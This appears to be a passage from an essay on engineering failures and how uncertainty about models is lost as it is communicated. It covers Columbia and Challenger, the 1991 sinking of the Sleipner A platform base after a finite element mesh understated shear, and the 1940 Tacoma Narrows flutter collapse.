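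In the Columbia case, the engineers themselves weakened the warning most when they overruled Crater's prediction. NASA also had set phrases for the two simplest conclusions, "safety of flight" and "turnaround issue", but none as convenient for "probably safe, according to a model used far outside its tests".

Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of how engineers developed nuclear missile guidance, offers a different explanation. The people who produced the technical knowledge were well aware of its weaknesses. People who were committed to the programme but did not do the technical work were the most certain, while critics and supporters of rival systems were also doubtful. MacKenzie called this pattern the *certainty trough* because uncertainty, plotted against distance from the technical work, dips in the middle. He sketched the curve rather than measuring it. The pattern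 implies that managers may be more confident than their analysts even if nobody deletes a caveat.

The certainty trough predicts that people who rely on an analysis without producing it will doubt it less than either its producers or people farther from the programme. Ham and her colleagues fit this prediction. An engineer at NASA's Langley centre, who was farther from the programme, was worried enough to arrange simulations of a landing with two flat tyres, although he was a concerned colleague rather than a rival. But the theory does not explain why Boeing's analysts, who had done the calculations, told Rocha that they were confident.

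In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term *structural secrecy* for the way an organisation's structure can keep people from knowing things that nobody is trying to hide. Specialists work in separate offices, people at each level shorten what they pass on, and formal rules determine what counts as evidence. If this is right, warnings will get lost as they pass from one office to another, and replacing the managers won't solve the problem.

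The requests for pictures are the best example. They went up by separate routes, and Rocha's went through the engineering directorate, so managers saw it as something engineers wanted rather than something the mission needed. Ham asked the people who would normally have a requirement for pictures, and they truthfully said they had none. The board also argued that replacing individuals would not fix NASA, but Vaughan advised the board, and its chapter comparing the two shuttle accidents draws on her work, so this is not independent support for her view.

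These explanations are compatible, but they suggest different remedies. If uncertainty absorption is the main problem, sending managers the evidence should help a lot, but one exchange suggests that it might not have been enough. On 22 January, about an hour after NASA withdrew the request for pictures, Ham asked whether foam was too light ever to cause dangerous damage. Austin answered "NO" that afternoon and explained that foam could cause the loss of part of the shuttle's structure. He listed the carbon panels among the most critical areas. Ham now had a written warning from a senior colleague, with reasons, but she did not reopen the request.

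Her reasons may have had little to do with missing information. Schomburg, whom she trusted, expected nothing worse than a shallow gouge. She was also due to help manage the next launch, which NASA's rules would have delayed if foam turned out to be a serious hazard. We cannot tell from the emails how much each reason mattered.

### Challenger's erosion equation

The shuttle programme had gone wrong in a similar way in 1986, when Challenger broke up 73 seconds after launch. Hot gas had escaped through a booster rocket joint that rubber O-rings were supposed to seal. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the investigating commission, examined the engineers' model of O-ring damage in *Personal Observations on the Reliability of the Shuttle* (1986), an appendix to the commission's report.

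Gas had eroded O-rings on earlier flights. To predict how deep the erosion could go, engineers used accepted physics to calculate the heat that a jet of gas would deliver to the ring. They then assumed that the depth depended only on this heat, and fitted a line to a logarithmic plot of measurements on a similar material. The best fit made erosion proportional to the heat raised to the power 0.58. After they adjusted some other constants, the model matched the erosion seen in flight, which had reached a third of the ring's radius.

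In a separate experiment, a ring had failed only when it was cut one full radius deep. Officials therefore claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had not meant the rings to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong rather than a measure of safety. The equation did not justify much confidence either. Some of the measurements used to fit it were twice as high as the fitted line and others were half as high, and the strength of the gas jet depended on holes in the putty that nobody could predict.

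A rough calculation shows that two errors of ordinary size would use up the whole factor-of-three margin. Suppose the model predicts erosion of one third of the radius. Scatter as large as that seen in the data could double this to two thirds. If the jet also delivered twice the expected heat, the erosion would grow by a further factor of 2^0.58, or about 1.5, which brings it to the full radius. The equation also didn't account for cold rubber being stiff and slow to seal a gap, the effect that mattered most on the day of the accident.

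Feynman found an even larger gap in estimates of the overall risk. Working engineers put the chance of losing a shuttle at roughly 1 in 100 per flight, while managers put it at 1 in 100,000. At the managers' rate, NASA could launch a shuttle every day for nearly 300 years and expect to lose only one. These were informal opinions, but the actual loss rate was close to the engineers' figure, with two shuttles lost in the first 113 flights.

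Engineers disagreed with one another as well as with managers. Feynman reported that NASA's engineers put the chance of a main engine failure at 1 in 300, engineers at the company that built the engines put it at 1 in 10,000, and NASA's management put it at 1 in 100,000. Under MacKenzie's theory, the builders should have been the most doubtful, but they were far more confident than NASA's engineers.

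NASA later produced formal risk estimates. Tufte reviewed them before a 2006 flight and told the agency that they left out mistaken analysis by people on the ground, which he thought accounted for about 1.3 of the 2 shuttle losses. That figure is only a guess, but an estimate that covers hardware failures and assumes people will always interpret the evidence correctly is bound to be too low.

The night before Challenger's launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended waiting for warmer weather. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, later said that he had "no data to quantify it" but knew the cold was taking them away from their experience of safe launches. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that before both the Challenger and Columbia accidents, managers asked engineers to prove that flying was unsafe, when they should have asked for proof that it was safe.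 Engineers who warn that a model is being used outside its tested range can rarely prove the danger, because the data they would need are usually missing.

### What experiments have tested

Messages lose detail even without managers, deadlines or slides. Mehdi Moussaïd, Henry Brighton and Wolfgang Gaissmaier tested this in *The Amplification of Risk in Experimental Diffusion Chains* (2015). They gave one person articles about the benefits and harms of triclosan, a controversial antibacterial chemical. That person talked to a second, who talked to a third, and so on through chains of ten people. The messages became shorter and less accurate, and came to differ between chains. People passed on their sense of the risk more faithfully than the facts, because they adjusted what they said to suit their existing views.

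This resembles what happened to the Columbia analysis, where people kept repeating the conclusion "no safety issue" without the reasons for it. In the experiment, though, people who started out worried tended to pass on the worry, so a chain could exaggerate a risk as easily as play it down. The comparison is also limited because the participants had no technical training, no documents to check and no decision to make. They discussed whether a chemical was harmful, which is easier to grasp than whether an equation still works outside the conditions it was tested in.

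Experts may also leave out their doubts for fear of losing people's trust. Anne Marthe van der Bles, Sander van der Linden, Alexandra Freeman and colleagues tested whether this happens in *The Effects of Communicating Uncertainty on Public Trust in Facts and Numbers* (2020). Their five experiments, one of them on the BBC News website, involved 5,780 people in total. Participants read figures on subjects such as immigration and global warming, with or without a statement of uncertainty. Those who saw the statement regarded the figures as less certain, but trusted the figures and their source only slightly less. This loss of trust occurred mostly when the uncertainty was expressed in words rather than numbers.

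McCormack described the uncertainty in words, as "a lot of uncertainty," but the engineers could have given numbers, such as the wide range of depths their equation allowed. We don't know whether numbers would have changed the managers' minds. The participants in these experiments were members of the public reading published statistics, and the researchers measured trust rather than action. Neither study tested whether a manager who learns that a model is outside its tested range will ask for photographs or delay a launch.

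## Sleipner A, 1991: a trusted finite element program and a mesh too crude for one corner

Unlike the Columbia engineers, who knew they were using Crater far outside the range it had been tested in, the engineers who designed the concrete base of the Sleipner A gas platform thought they were doing familiar work. They were applying a standard method, with well-tested software, to a type of structure that had succeeded eleven times. On 23 August 1991, the base sprang a leak during a test in a fjord near Stavanger, Norway, and sank. The analysis had underestimated the force at the ends of one type of wall by almost half.

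Norwegian Contractors was building the base for Statoil, Norway's state oil company. It was the builder's twelfth Condeep platform, a type held in place on the seabed by its own weight, and at 110 metres high it was fairly small for a Condeep.

### Walls thin enough to float

The base was a cluster of 24 hollow concrete cells, each with a radius of 12 metres. Four of them continued upwards as shafts to carry the deck. Where the inner walls met, they enclosed 32 small triangular gaps called tricells. The tricells were open at the top, so they filled with seawater once the tops of the cells went under. The water then pushed outwards on the tricell walls, and nothing pushed back if the space on the other side was dry.

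The walls faced their highest pressure during construction, when the base sat about 20 metres deeper than it would in use. To fit the deck, the builders had to lower the base until it was nearly submerged, float the deck over it and pump out water so that the base rose and lifted the deck. Collins, Vecchio and colleagues (2000) explain in *Failure of an Offshore Platform* that much thicker walls would have made the base float badly or not at all, so the designers worked with rather low safety factors.

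The base was about 5 metres short of the planned depth when people on board heard a loud bang at 05:49, followed by two smaller ones. Almost 1,000 tonnes of water a minute poured into the drilling shaft, according to the Norwegian Petroleum Museum's *The Sleipner sinking and Draugen* (2018), and the pumps could not keep up. The base sank about 18 minutes later. All 22 people on board escaped unhurt. The structure had cost about $180 million, and Collins and colleagues put the total loss at about $700 million.

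Sleipner A imploded as it sank, leaving little but rubble to examine. *Statoil Cites Design Errors in Sleipner Structure Loss* (Oil & Gas Journal, 1991) reported that Statoil's investigators considered 24 other causes before concluding that a wall between a tricell and the drilling shaft had cracked. They traced the weakness to the design calculations.

### The force at the end of a wall

The wall failed in shear, which means that one part of it slid past the next, as when scissors cut paper. Anyone can work out the shear by hand. Take a strip of wall one metre high that spans a distance L between its supports, with water pressing evenly on it at a pressure p. The total force on the strip is p × L. The strip is symmetrical, so each end must carry half:

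V = p × L ÷ 2

NAFEMS's *The Sleipner Incident* (2016), an exercise for engineers based on a simplified tricell, uses a span of 5 metres. Engineers often state water pressure as a *head*, the depth of water that would produce it, and each metre adds about 10 kilonewtons per square metre. At a head of 65 metres, roughly where the wall failed, the pressure is 650 kilonewtons per square metre. The force on the strip is 3,250 kilonewtons, and each end carries half of that, 1,625 kilonewtons, or about the weight of 165 tonnes.

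Statoil's investigators found that the computer analysis had given only 53% of the correct shear. For this strip, the analysis would have given about 860 kilonewtons. Other sources put the shortfall at 43% or 45% instead of 47%, which makes little difference to what follows.

The hand calculation needs no information about the concrete, because the supports must hold back the whole load however the wall bends. The force bending the wall at its ends does depend on how much the corners give way. In the NAFEMS exercise, a hand calculation that assumes rigid corners overstates this force by about a seventh, which errs on the safe side.

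### How the computer analysis lost half the shear

No exact formula covers a structure as complicated as the whole base, so engineers use the *finite element method*. They divide the structure into a mesh of small blocks, or elements, joined at their corners. The program calculates how far each corner moves under the load, then works out the stresses inside each block from its change in shape. It allows only simple changes of shape within a block, so the stresses are approximate and may not balance the load exactly, though smaller blocks usually make them more accurate.

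Norwegian Contractors' model had about 23,000 elements, but only four spanned a tricell wall. With the computers available, engineers could model the entire base only by using large elements. Engineers commonly deal with this by building a second, finer model of any area that worries them, but nobody did so for the tricell corners.

Four elements are too few to show the shear at the end of the wall. Shear is zero in the middle of the span and rises steadily towards each end. If four equal elements cover 5 metres, the centre of the last one is 0.625 metres from the end, where the shear is only 75% of its maximum. An engineer who took even an exact value at that centre as the largest shear in the wall would underestimate it by a quarter. The engineer could extrapolate from the centres to the end, but only if the values at the centres were right.

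The shape of the elements made those values wrong. In a rectangular element, the calculated stress at the centre matches the average shear across the wall at that point, which NAFEMS calls a "happy coincidence". This match is lost when the element is skewed. With a distorted mesh similar to the one used for Sleipner, the exercise gave a shear 48% too low at the element's centre and 62% below the true value at the wall's end. These errors are consistent with each other. If the true shear at the centre is about 75% of the maximum, a reading of 52% of that shear is 39% of the maximum, a shortfall of 61%.

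The sharp corner at the end of the wall also caused errors. In theory, the stress at a perfectly sharp inner corner is infinite, which ordinary elements cannot reproduce, and the error spreads into nearby elements. Even on the finest mesh in the exercise, adding up the stresses on each side of the wall's end gave two values for the shear that differed by about 20% of the true shear.

The same kind of program could still have given the correct shear. The forces that the elements exert on one another at their corners balance the load, and adding up those forces at the end of the wall gives exactly p × L ÷ 2 on even the crudest mesh. The error came from the method of getting the shear from the stresses.

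### A validated program and an unvalidated analysis

The engineers had good reason to trust NASTRAN, their finite element program. According to Wackers's *Resonating Cultures* (2004), a history of the design based on company reports and interviews, they had already used it in ten large studies. But neither that experience nor verification of the program could show that a new mesh was fine enough to calculate the shear accurately at one particular corner. To check this, the engineers would have had to refine the mesh until the result stopped changing, or compare the result with a hand calculation.

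Veritec, which carried out independent checks, warned that long, narrow elements in the mesh might make the results inaccurate. Norwegian Contractors' team responded by having two consultants review every place where the model used irregular elements. The consultants proposed corrections in several places, including the domes on top of the cells, but the team left the tricell elements as they were.

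According to Wackers, NASTRAN's handbook reported generally good results for elements skewed by up to 45 degrees, and those in the tricells were skewed by 13 and 26 degrees. But Veritec was concerned about how long and narrow the elements were, which the skew angle doesn't measure. One consultant also found similar skewed elements in the approved design of an earlier platform, Gullfaks C, but they were in its domes, so they were poor evidence about shear at the ends of a tricell wall.

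This warning reached people who could act on it, unlike many of the warnings in the Columbia case. They spent time on it but came to the wrong conclusion because they asked whether such elements were generally acceptable instead of testing how they affected the calculated shear in that wall.

### A strength formula that passed the wall anyway

The designers also overestimated the strength of the tricell walls. They used a formula from the Norwegian concrete code of 1977, which drew on the American code of 1971. The walls were under compression along their length, which helps concrete resist shear by holding cracks closed, but the formula greatly overstated this effect.

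After the sinking, Dr. techn. Olav Olsen, the engineering firm responsible for the structural design, hired Michael Collins and Frank Vecchio of the University of Toronto to study the failure. They used software built on their own laboratory tests of reinforced concrete. The results, with the other figures that Collins and colleagues give, were:

| Head of water | What it represents |
|---|---|
| 62 m | Failure according to the Toronto analysis |
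| About 65 m | Estimated head when the wall actually failed |
| 70 m | Head the wall had to withstand safely |
| 105 m | Strength needed for a safety factor of 1.5 |
| 120 m | Failure according to the code formula |

The Toronto model gave the 62-metre figure on its first run, which makes the close match to the real figure impressive, although the analysts were studying a failure that had already happened. Norwegian Contractors also commissioned full-scale tests of eight sections, which confirmed the explanation.

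The table shows that the wall would have passed even with a better mesh. With the correct shear, the code formula still predicted failure at 120 metres, well above the required 105. The wall might also have passed if only the formula had been corrected. If a wall that really fails at 65 metres is analysed with only 53% of its true shear, its predicted failure depth is roughly 65 ÷ 0.53, or 123 metres.

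Statoil's investigators found that even correct forces would not have guaranteed a correct design, because the corner joint needed a detailed analysis of its own. The designers had given it the same shear reinforcement as the adjacent walls.

That reinforcement could have saved the base. *Stirrups* are steel bars that run through a wall and tie its two faces together, which stops shear cracks from opening. The tricell walls had stirrups lower down, but they ended just below the place where the wall failed. Straight bars about a metre long, with a steel plate at each end, crossed the corner, and the crack ran around their ends. The Toronto team ran 14 analyses of different arrangements. Either extending the stirrups upwards or making the straight bars about half a metre longer would have let the wall withstand about 20 metres more head of water, for a total of a little over 80 metres. That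 was less than the required 105 metres but enough to survive the planned test.

Two engineers at Olav Olsen told Wackers that someone had proposed a minimum amount of reinforcement at every level, whatever the calculations showed. The designers rejected this because it would add cost and weight, and because they trusted the calculations. Weight mattered more than usual because Statoil had announced, after signing the contract, that the deck would be heavier than planned.

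### What eleven successes were evidence for

Norwegian Contractors had never lost a platform. Wackers found, however, that Sleipner A differed from its predecessors in several ways that affected the tricells or the chance of noticing a mistake:

| Feature | Earlier platforms | Sleipner A |
|---|---|---|
| Overall structural analysis | Outside specialists | Norwegian Contractors, for the first time |
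| Program | SESAM | NASTRAN |
| Tops of the tricells | Closed on the Gullfaks platforms, with pipes to control the water | Open, with a hole 50 cm wide |
| Wall thickness | Thicker on the Gullfaks platforms | Reduced to save weight and concrete |
| Tricell corners | No added triangle | A triangle of concrete in each corner |
| Steel across the corners | Bent bars shaped like bicycle handlebars | Straight bars with plates at the ends |
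| Client's review | Substantial time spent by Statoil's own staff | Fewer hours, with Veritec checking selected documents |

Each of these decisions had a reason. The outside specialists were switching to a new version of SESAM, which Norwegian Contractors' engineers trusted less than NASTRAN. An outside offer to do the analysis also allowed for twice as many hours as the company's own estimate.

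After thinning the walls, the team found that the tricell walls were too long for their thickness. Filling in the corners with triangles shortened the span and reduced the load on each wall with very little extra concrete, and colleagues considered this a smart solution. But it also unexpectedly cut the number of elements across each wall in the computer model from six to four, which made the calculated load less accurate.

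Cracks had already formed in the tricell corners of Statfjord A, built in the 1970s, and the engineers responded by changing the shape of the corners and adding the handlebar bars. On the Gullfaks platforms, the closed tops also let the builders lower the pressure inside the tricells. Sleipner A had neither the bars nor this way of lowering the pressure.

The eleven platforms were good evidence that Norwegian Contractors could build, float and install a base of this type, and they supported using finite element analysis for the structure as a whole. But they provided little evidence that this mesh gave the right shear at the ends of these thinner walls under the full pressure of the sea. The record was also short. Even if all twelve platforms had been identical and each had a one in five chance of being lost, the first eleven would still all succeed about 9% of the time (0.8^11).

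The base for Shell's Draugen platform was also under construction when Sleipner A sank, and its design contained the same error. Shell stopped work for about three months until independent analyses agreed with the full-scale tests. Sigbjørn Egeland, who managed the work for Shell, told the Norwegian Petroleum Museum that his confidence in Norwegian Contractors had been boundless until then. Afterwards, he wanted independent experts to test every important conclusion.

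### Error, optimisation or the size of the wall

In *Lessons to be Learned from the Sleipner Accident* (1997), Ivar Holand blames two simultaneous errors: a serious inaccuracy in the finite element analysis and poor detailing of the reinforcement. Holand worked at SINTEF, the research institute that advised Statoil's investigators. In a 1994 paper, Bernt Jakobsen, a senior engineer at Norwegian Contractors, and F. Rosendahl also attributed the failure to errors. A professor in Trondheim told Wackers that any second-year student with a slide rule would have seen that the results were wrong.

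Wackers disputes this. He accepts the technical findings but argues there was "no error" during the work. No rule prohibited skewed elements or set the number needed across a wall. The engineers used their judgement, their design passed the required reviews, and each change looked harmless or better than what it replaced. In his view, they optimised the platform until it failed, and investigators who already knew the outcome then described some of their choices as mistakes. He adds that Statoil and Norwegian Contractors needed a specific fault they could fix quickly, while the lawyers needed someone to hold liable.

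His account explains well why nobody noticed the problem, and Collins and colleagues add another reason. The software checked several thousand locations under several hundred combinations of load and picked out the critical ones, which the engineers could then check by hand. It did not pick out the ends of the tricell walls because the results understated the load on them and overstated their strength. The hand calculation takes a minute once somebody suspects that wall, but the choice of where to look depended on the results that needed checking.

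Still, the claim of "no error" goes too far. Wackers counts something as an error only if it breaks a clear rule, but a calculated shear force too small to balance the water pressure is wrong whether or not a handbook forbids the mesh. The formula for checking it was elementary, and the cracks in Statfjord A were a reason to apply it to the tricells without waiting for the software. His evidence is also biased, since one of his main sources is a report that the design team wrote to answer accusations in the liability case. That case ended in a settlement in which, according to Lindberg's *Sleipner A GBS*, Norwegian Contractors and its owner, Aker, paid the insurers and other claimants 340 million kroner without admitting liability.

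Some engineers have suggested that the wall's thickness also contributed. Thick concrete without stirrups fails at a lower shear stress than thin concrete (the *size effect*). Collins, Quach and Bentz (2020), in *Shear Behaviour of Thick Slabs*, report that the traditional American shear rules came from tests on small specimens and can dangerously overstate the strength of very thick slabs. They tested a strip 4 metres thick alongside one 300 millimetres thick. The Crater problem also involved small tests, but those made the model look conservative, while the shear tests led to a formula that was unsafe for large structures.

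It is less clear how much the size effect mattered at Sleipner. The wall in the NAFEMS exercise is 0.55 metres thick, much closer to the thinner strip than to the 4-metre one. One estimate is that the effect reduced the real wall's shear strength by about 40%. If so, it would lower the code formula's 120 metres to about 72 and leave little of the overestimate to be explained by the formula's treatment of compression. But Collins and colleagues attribute the overestimate to compression and don't mention size in their account of the failure. The two explanations cover most of the same gap, so adding them together would underestimate the wall's strength. The American code has since added a size-effect factor for concrete with less than the minimum shear reinforcement, according to *Experimental Investigation of Size Effect on Shear Strength* (2024).

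### A replacement designed by hand

Statoil had promised to deliver gas to European buyers from 1 October 1993, so it needed a new base quickly. Finding and correcting the faults in the design software would have taken a long time, and the lost production was worth perhaps $1 million a day. The engineers went back to the slide-rule methods they had used for the first Condeep platforms two decades earlier. By the time the new computer results arrived, they had designed the whole structure by hand and most of it was standing. Wackers describes the order differently, with hand calculations used to check the computer analysis, but he agrees that the team no longer relied on the program alone.

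The builders also made the walls thicker, improved the tricell corners and used much more reinforcement. They ran full-scale tests before each new stage of loading, a precaution that Wackers thinks nobody would have approved before the accident. They joined the deck to the new base in late April 1993, and the platform delivered gas on time. For shear at the ends of the tricell walls, the hand methods were clearly better than the analysis the engineers had relied on for the first base. The second base's success does not show that the hand methods were more accurate overall, because the thicker walls and extra steel would have allowed for sizeable errors in the calculations.

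## Tacoma Narrows, 1940: a theory of static loads applied to a very slender bridge

The designer of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge in Washington State had calculated the steady forces correctly, so the kind of hand calculation that could have revealed the Sleipner engineers' mistake would not have saved the bridge. It opened in July 1940 with the third-longest suspension span in the world. On 7 November it began to twist in a wind of 42 miles per hour, and about an hour later most of the main span fell into the water. The three people who had been in cars on the bridge crawled to safety.

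The designer, Leon Moisseiff, relied on deflection theory, which engineers had used for large suspension bridges since 1909. It dealt with static loads, the steady forces of weight, traffic and wind. It left out the forces that arise when a bridge moves in the wind. Those forces had mattered little on the wide or heavy bridges where the theory had succeeded.

### Why a heavy bridge needs less stiffening

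The deck of a suspension bridge hangs from cables strung between towers. A heavy vehicle pulls the cables down where it stands and raises them elsewhere, so engineers used to run a deep truss along the deck to spread the load. They sized the truss with an older method that ignored how the load changed the cables' shape.

The Austrian engineer Josef Melan took that change into account. A cable under tension resists a change of shape, as a taut clothes line does, and a heavy bridge keeps its cables very taut. If the bridge weighs w per foot over a span L, and the cables sag by f in the middle, their horizontal tension is:

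H = w × L² ÷ (8 × f)

The Tacoma bridge weighed 5,700 pounds per foot, spanned 2,800 feet and had a cable sag of 232 feet, so the total tension H in its two cables was about 24 million pounds. Tension is higher when a bridge is heavier, its span is longer or its cables hang flatter, and the truss then carries less of the load.

STRUCTURE's *Galloping Gertie, Part 1* (2022) traces how engineers applied Melan's theory. The Williamsburg Bridge in New York, the last major bridge designed by the old method, had a truss 40 feet deep. Moisseiff used the theory for the nearby Manhattan Bridge, which opened in 1909 with a truss 25 feet deep. Othmar Ammann then left the stiffening truss off the George Washington Bridge almost entirely. These bridges carried their traffic, and engineers' confidence in the theory came largely from that record, which was good evidence about static loads.

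Moisseiff and Lienhard (1933), in *Suspension Bridges under the Action of Lateral Forces*, extended the theory to a steady wind from the side. When the wind pushes the deck sideways, the hangers tilt and the deck's weight pulls it back, like a pendulum. The cables therefore take part of the wind load, and the deck can be narrower than if it had to resist the wind alone.

### A bridge unlike its predecessors

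Clark Eldridge, an engineer for the state, first designed the Tacoma bridge with trusses 25 feet deep, at an estimated cost of $11 million. Moisseiff told the federal agency funding the project that he could bring this down to $7 million. He kept Eldridge's width but replaced the trusses with solid steel girders only 8 feet deep. Most of the dimensions below come from WSDOT's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge history*, published by the state's transportation department:

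| Bridge | Main span | Width | Depth of truss or girder | Width to span | Depth to span |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| George Washington (1931) | 3,500 ft | 106 ft | almost no truss | 1:33 | – |
| Golden Gate (1937) | 4,200 ft | 90 ft | 25 ft | 1:47 | 1:168 |
| Bronx-Whitestone (1939) | 2,300 ft | 74 ft | 11 ft | 1:31 | 1:209 |
| Eldridge's Tacoma design (1938) | 2,600 ft | 39 ft | 25 ft | 1:67 | 1:104 |
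| Tacoma Narrows (1940) | 2,800 ft | 39 ft | 8 ft | 1:72 | 1:350 |

The George Washington Bridge was a poor precedent for leaving out the truss, because it weighed 31,000 pounds per foot, over five times as much as the Tacoma bridge. But the Tacoma bridge had only two lanes, so its own weight still accounted for about six sevenths of the force in its cables, which made it stiff enough by the standard of deflection theory. The share of cable force that comes from a bridge's own weight is a good guide to how much traffic will bend it, but not to what happens once the wind sets it moving.

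Eldridge's design was nearly as narrow as Moisseiff's, but WSDOT reports that engineers who have studied it closely think a bridge built to it would still be standing. The narrow deck probably would not have brought the bridge down without the shallow girders.

Three engineers reviewed Moisseiff's design for the state in August 1938. They had no time to check the stresses, but wrote that they had "full confidence in Mr. Moisseiff". They knew that no one had built such a narrow bridge at this length. They believed deflection theory had proved that the only limit on narrowness was how far the deck could swing sideways before it frightened drivers. They added that the span could be considerably longer at the same width.

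T. L. Condron, who also reviewed the plans, was less comfortable. He admitted he was not qualified to check a long suspension bridge. He thought the design was "probably technically sound notwithstanding its narrowness", but he asked the state to consider a wider deck before it awarded the contract. The state kept the narrow deck. Condron had noticed that the bridge was outside previous experience, but he could not say what would go wrong. The reviewers also had less of a record to rely on than they may have thought, because Moisseiff had been a consultant on the earlier bridges and had never before been the chief designer of a large one.

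The reviewers were right about the steady push of the wind. At 42 miles per hour, the pressure is about 4.5 pounds per square foot, or 36 pounds on each foot of length of a girder 8 feet deep. Even if the girder's blunt shape doubled this, the push would have been little more than 1% of the bridge's weight. Engineers routinely designed for much stronger winds, and the official investigators agreed that the bridge could safely resist the static loads from such winds.

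### How a steady wind twisted the deck

The deck had moved up and down in waves since construction, which earned the bridge the nickname "Galloping Gertie". On the morning of the collapse, it rose and fell 38 times a minute. Then it began to twist 12 times a minute, tilting the road up to 45 degrees each way, according to STRUCTURE's *Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure 1940*. A band connecting the deck to the north cable at mid-span had probably slipped, which made it easier for the two sides of the deck to move in opposite directions.

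Engineers call the twisting motion *torsional flutter*. Roughly, it works like this:

1. A small twist tilts the deck, so the wind meets it at an angle.
2. The air cannot follow the blunt edge of the girder. It breaks away and forms a swirl, or *vortex*, with low pressure inside.
3. The vortex drifts across the deck and pulls harder on one side than the other, which creates a twisting force.
4. The deck springs back. If the twisting force acts in the direction the deck is already turning, it adds energy to the motion.
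5. The deck swings further, and the larger twist creates a stronger force the next time.

Friction in the structure, or *damping*, takes energy out of every swing. In a light wind it takes out more than the wind puts in, and the twisting dies away. Above a certain wind speed, the balance reverses. Lecture notes on MIT OpenCourseWare reduce this to one equation for the angle of twist, θ:

θ″ + (b − a)θ′ + ω²θ = 0

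Here θ′ is the speed of the twisting and θ″ its acceleration. The constant ω sets the natural rate at which the deck twists back and forth, b is the damping, and a is the effect of the wind, which depends on wind speed. The size of the swings is proportional to e^((a − b)t/2), where t is time. If a is larger than b, the swings grow exponentially. If each swing were 5% larger than the last, a twist of 1 degree would reach 45 degrees after 78 swings, or six and a half minutes at 12 swings a minute.

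Physics textbooks have often used the bridge as an example of *resonance*, in which an outside force matches an object's natural rhythm, as when a parent pushes a swing at the right moments. K. Yusuf Billah and Robert Scanlan rejected this account of the collapse in *Resonance, Tacoma Narrows Bridge Failure, and Undergraduate Physics Textbooks* (1991). A steady wind sheds vortices from a blunt object at a regular rate, but for this deck the rate was about one per second, according to *Vertical and torsional vibrations before the collapse of the Tacoma Narrows*. The deck was twisting once every five seconds, so the vortices came too often to drive it.

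Wind speed also helps distinguish resonance from flutter. With resonance, the motion should peak at the wind speed that produces a rhythm matching the bridge's own, then weaken at higher speeds. AIP's *The Tacoma Narrows Bridge Collapse* quotes a 2003 article by Bernard Feldman, who found no such peak for the twisting. In flutter, the deck's motion controls the force, so the force vanishes if the deck stops moving. Green and Unruh (2006), in *The failure of the Tacoma Bridge*, attribute the collapse to this feedback, which they call negative damping. An earlier version, *Tacoma Bridge Failure*, likens it to a flute or a beer bottle, where a steady breath produces a vibration.

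The bridge's everyday bouncing may have an explanation closer to the textbook account. STRUCTURE reports that vortices synchronized with the deck's motion probably caused it, but that kind of motion limits its own size. Researchers still disagree about the details of the twisting. Billah and Scanlan thought vortices were essential to it but did not show how they drove it. Irvine (2009) considers it unclear whether the vortices synchronized with the deck were a cause of the twisting or an effect.

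### What engineers could have known

Ammann, von Karman and Woodruff investigated the collapse for the federal government. Their report, *The Failure of the Tacoma Narrows Bridge* (1941), attributed it to oscillations caused by the wind, which grew so large because the bridge was extraordinarily flexible and could absorb little energy. They concluded that the usual standards for rigidity under static forces "do not necessarily apply to dynamic forces". Their work included wind tunnel tests of how moving air changed the damping of a twisting model deck. Scanlan (2002), in *Observations on Low-Speed Aeroelasticity*, still considered the 1941 report the most accurate review of the collapse.

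The investigators were lenient about what the profession should have known. They wrote that "it was not realized" that forces which had wrecked much lighter and shorter bridges could affect one of this size. They also thought the funding agencies "entirely justified" in trusting the consultants' reputation. Ammann was not a neutral judge, because he had worked extensively with Moisseiff and his own Bronx-Whitestone Bridge had similar girders and was also moving in the wind.

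J. K. Finch, a professor of civil engineering at Columbia University, was harsher, writing four months after the collapse that such motions "were not new--they had simply been forgotten." Wind had destroyed or badly damaged ten suspension bridges between 1818 and 1889. John Roebling studied such failures before designing his own bridges, including the Brooklyn Bridge, and added diagonal cables to restrain wind-driven motion. *Theory and History of Suspension Bridge Design from 1823 to 1940* identifies this motion as a main reason that engineers adopted stiffening trusses.

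The truss had both spread the traffic load and controlled movement in the wind. Deflection theory correctly showed that a long, heavy bridge did not need one to spread the traffic load, and engineers then left it out without asking whether they still needed it to control movement in the wind.

Designers could plausibly believe that a modern bridge was too heavy for the wind to shake, because the last major failure had been fifty years earlier and the bridges that fell had been much smaller. That belief was harder to defend in the late 1930s, when several new bridges moved unexpectedly. Brady's *The 30-year failure cycle* describes motion ranging from small undulations on the Golden Gate to potentially destructive ones on the Thousand Islands Bridge.

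The clearest warning was the movement of the Tacoma bridge's own deck during construction. When the contractors noticed it, Moisseiff assured them that it was not a problem. David Glenn, the federal field engineer, refused to approve the bridge because he considered the design faulty, but his superiors overruled him. Moisseiff later told the state that two other bridges had moved in the same way, though less.

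Eldridge had objected to Moisseiff's changes, but he told a newspaper that the bouncing was harmless. He reasoned that the span could rise and fall 10 feet or more as the temperature changed, so a 4-foot bounce would not strain it. This static argument was about how far the deck moved, but the danger was that the wind could keep adding energy to the motion.

The state hired Frederick Farquharson of the University of Washington to study the movement, and he tested a 54-foot model in a wind tunnel. He recommended rounded coverings for the flat girders, and the state had already ordered the steel for them when the bridge fell. Ammann and colleagues doubted that such remedies would have been enough, and they found some evidence that streamlining would have made the twisting worse.

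The replacement bridge, which opened in 1950, has open trusses 33 feet deep. Engineers still use deflection theory, but they now also analyse how the wind will make a bridge move.

### A failure every thirty years?

In 1977, Paul Sibly and A. C. Walker argued that Tacoma Narrows belonged to a series. They examined 143 structural accidents and picked out cases in which engineers had extended a successful type of bridge until it failed:

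| Year | Bridge | Type | Main technical cause | Years since the last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1847 | Dee | Iron girders with ties | Girders buckled sideways | – |
| 1879 | Tay | Truss | Wind load | 32 |
| 1907 | Quebec | Cantilever | Members buckled under compression | 28 |
| 1940 | Tacoma Narrows | Suspension | Wind-driven motion | 33 |
| 1970 | Milford Haven and West Gate | Steel box girder | Thin plates buckled | 30 |

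In Sibly and Walker's explanation, an effect that is unimportant in the early bridges of a type comes to govern as engineers build larger ones. By then, engineers have forgotten why the design method worked and what its "limits of validity" were. Thirty years might be about how long one generation of engineers takes to lose touch with the next, though Sibly and Walker offered the timing only as a point for discussion.

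Henry Petroski, an engineer at Duke University, used it to forecast a major failure around 2000, most likely of a cable-stayed bridge, in which straight cables run from the towers to the deck. The Geophysical Institute's *Bridge into Troubled Waters* reported the prediction at the time, but no such bridge failed.

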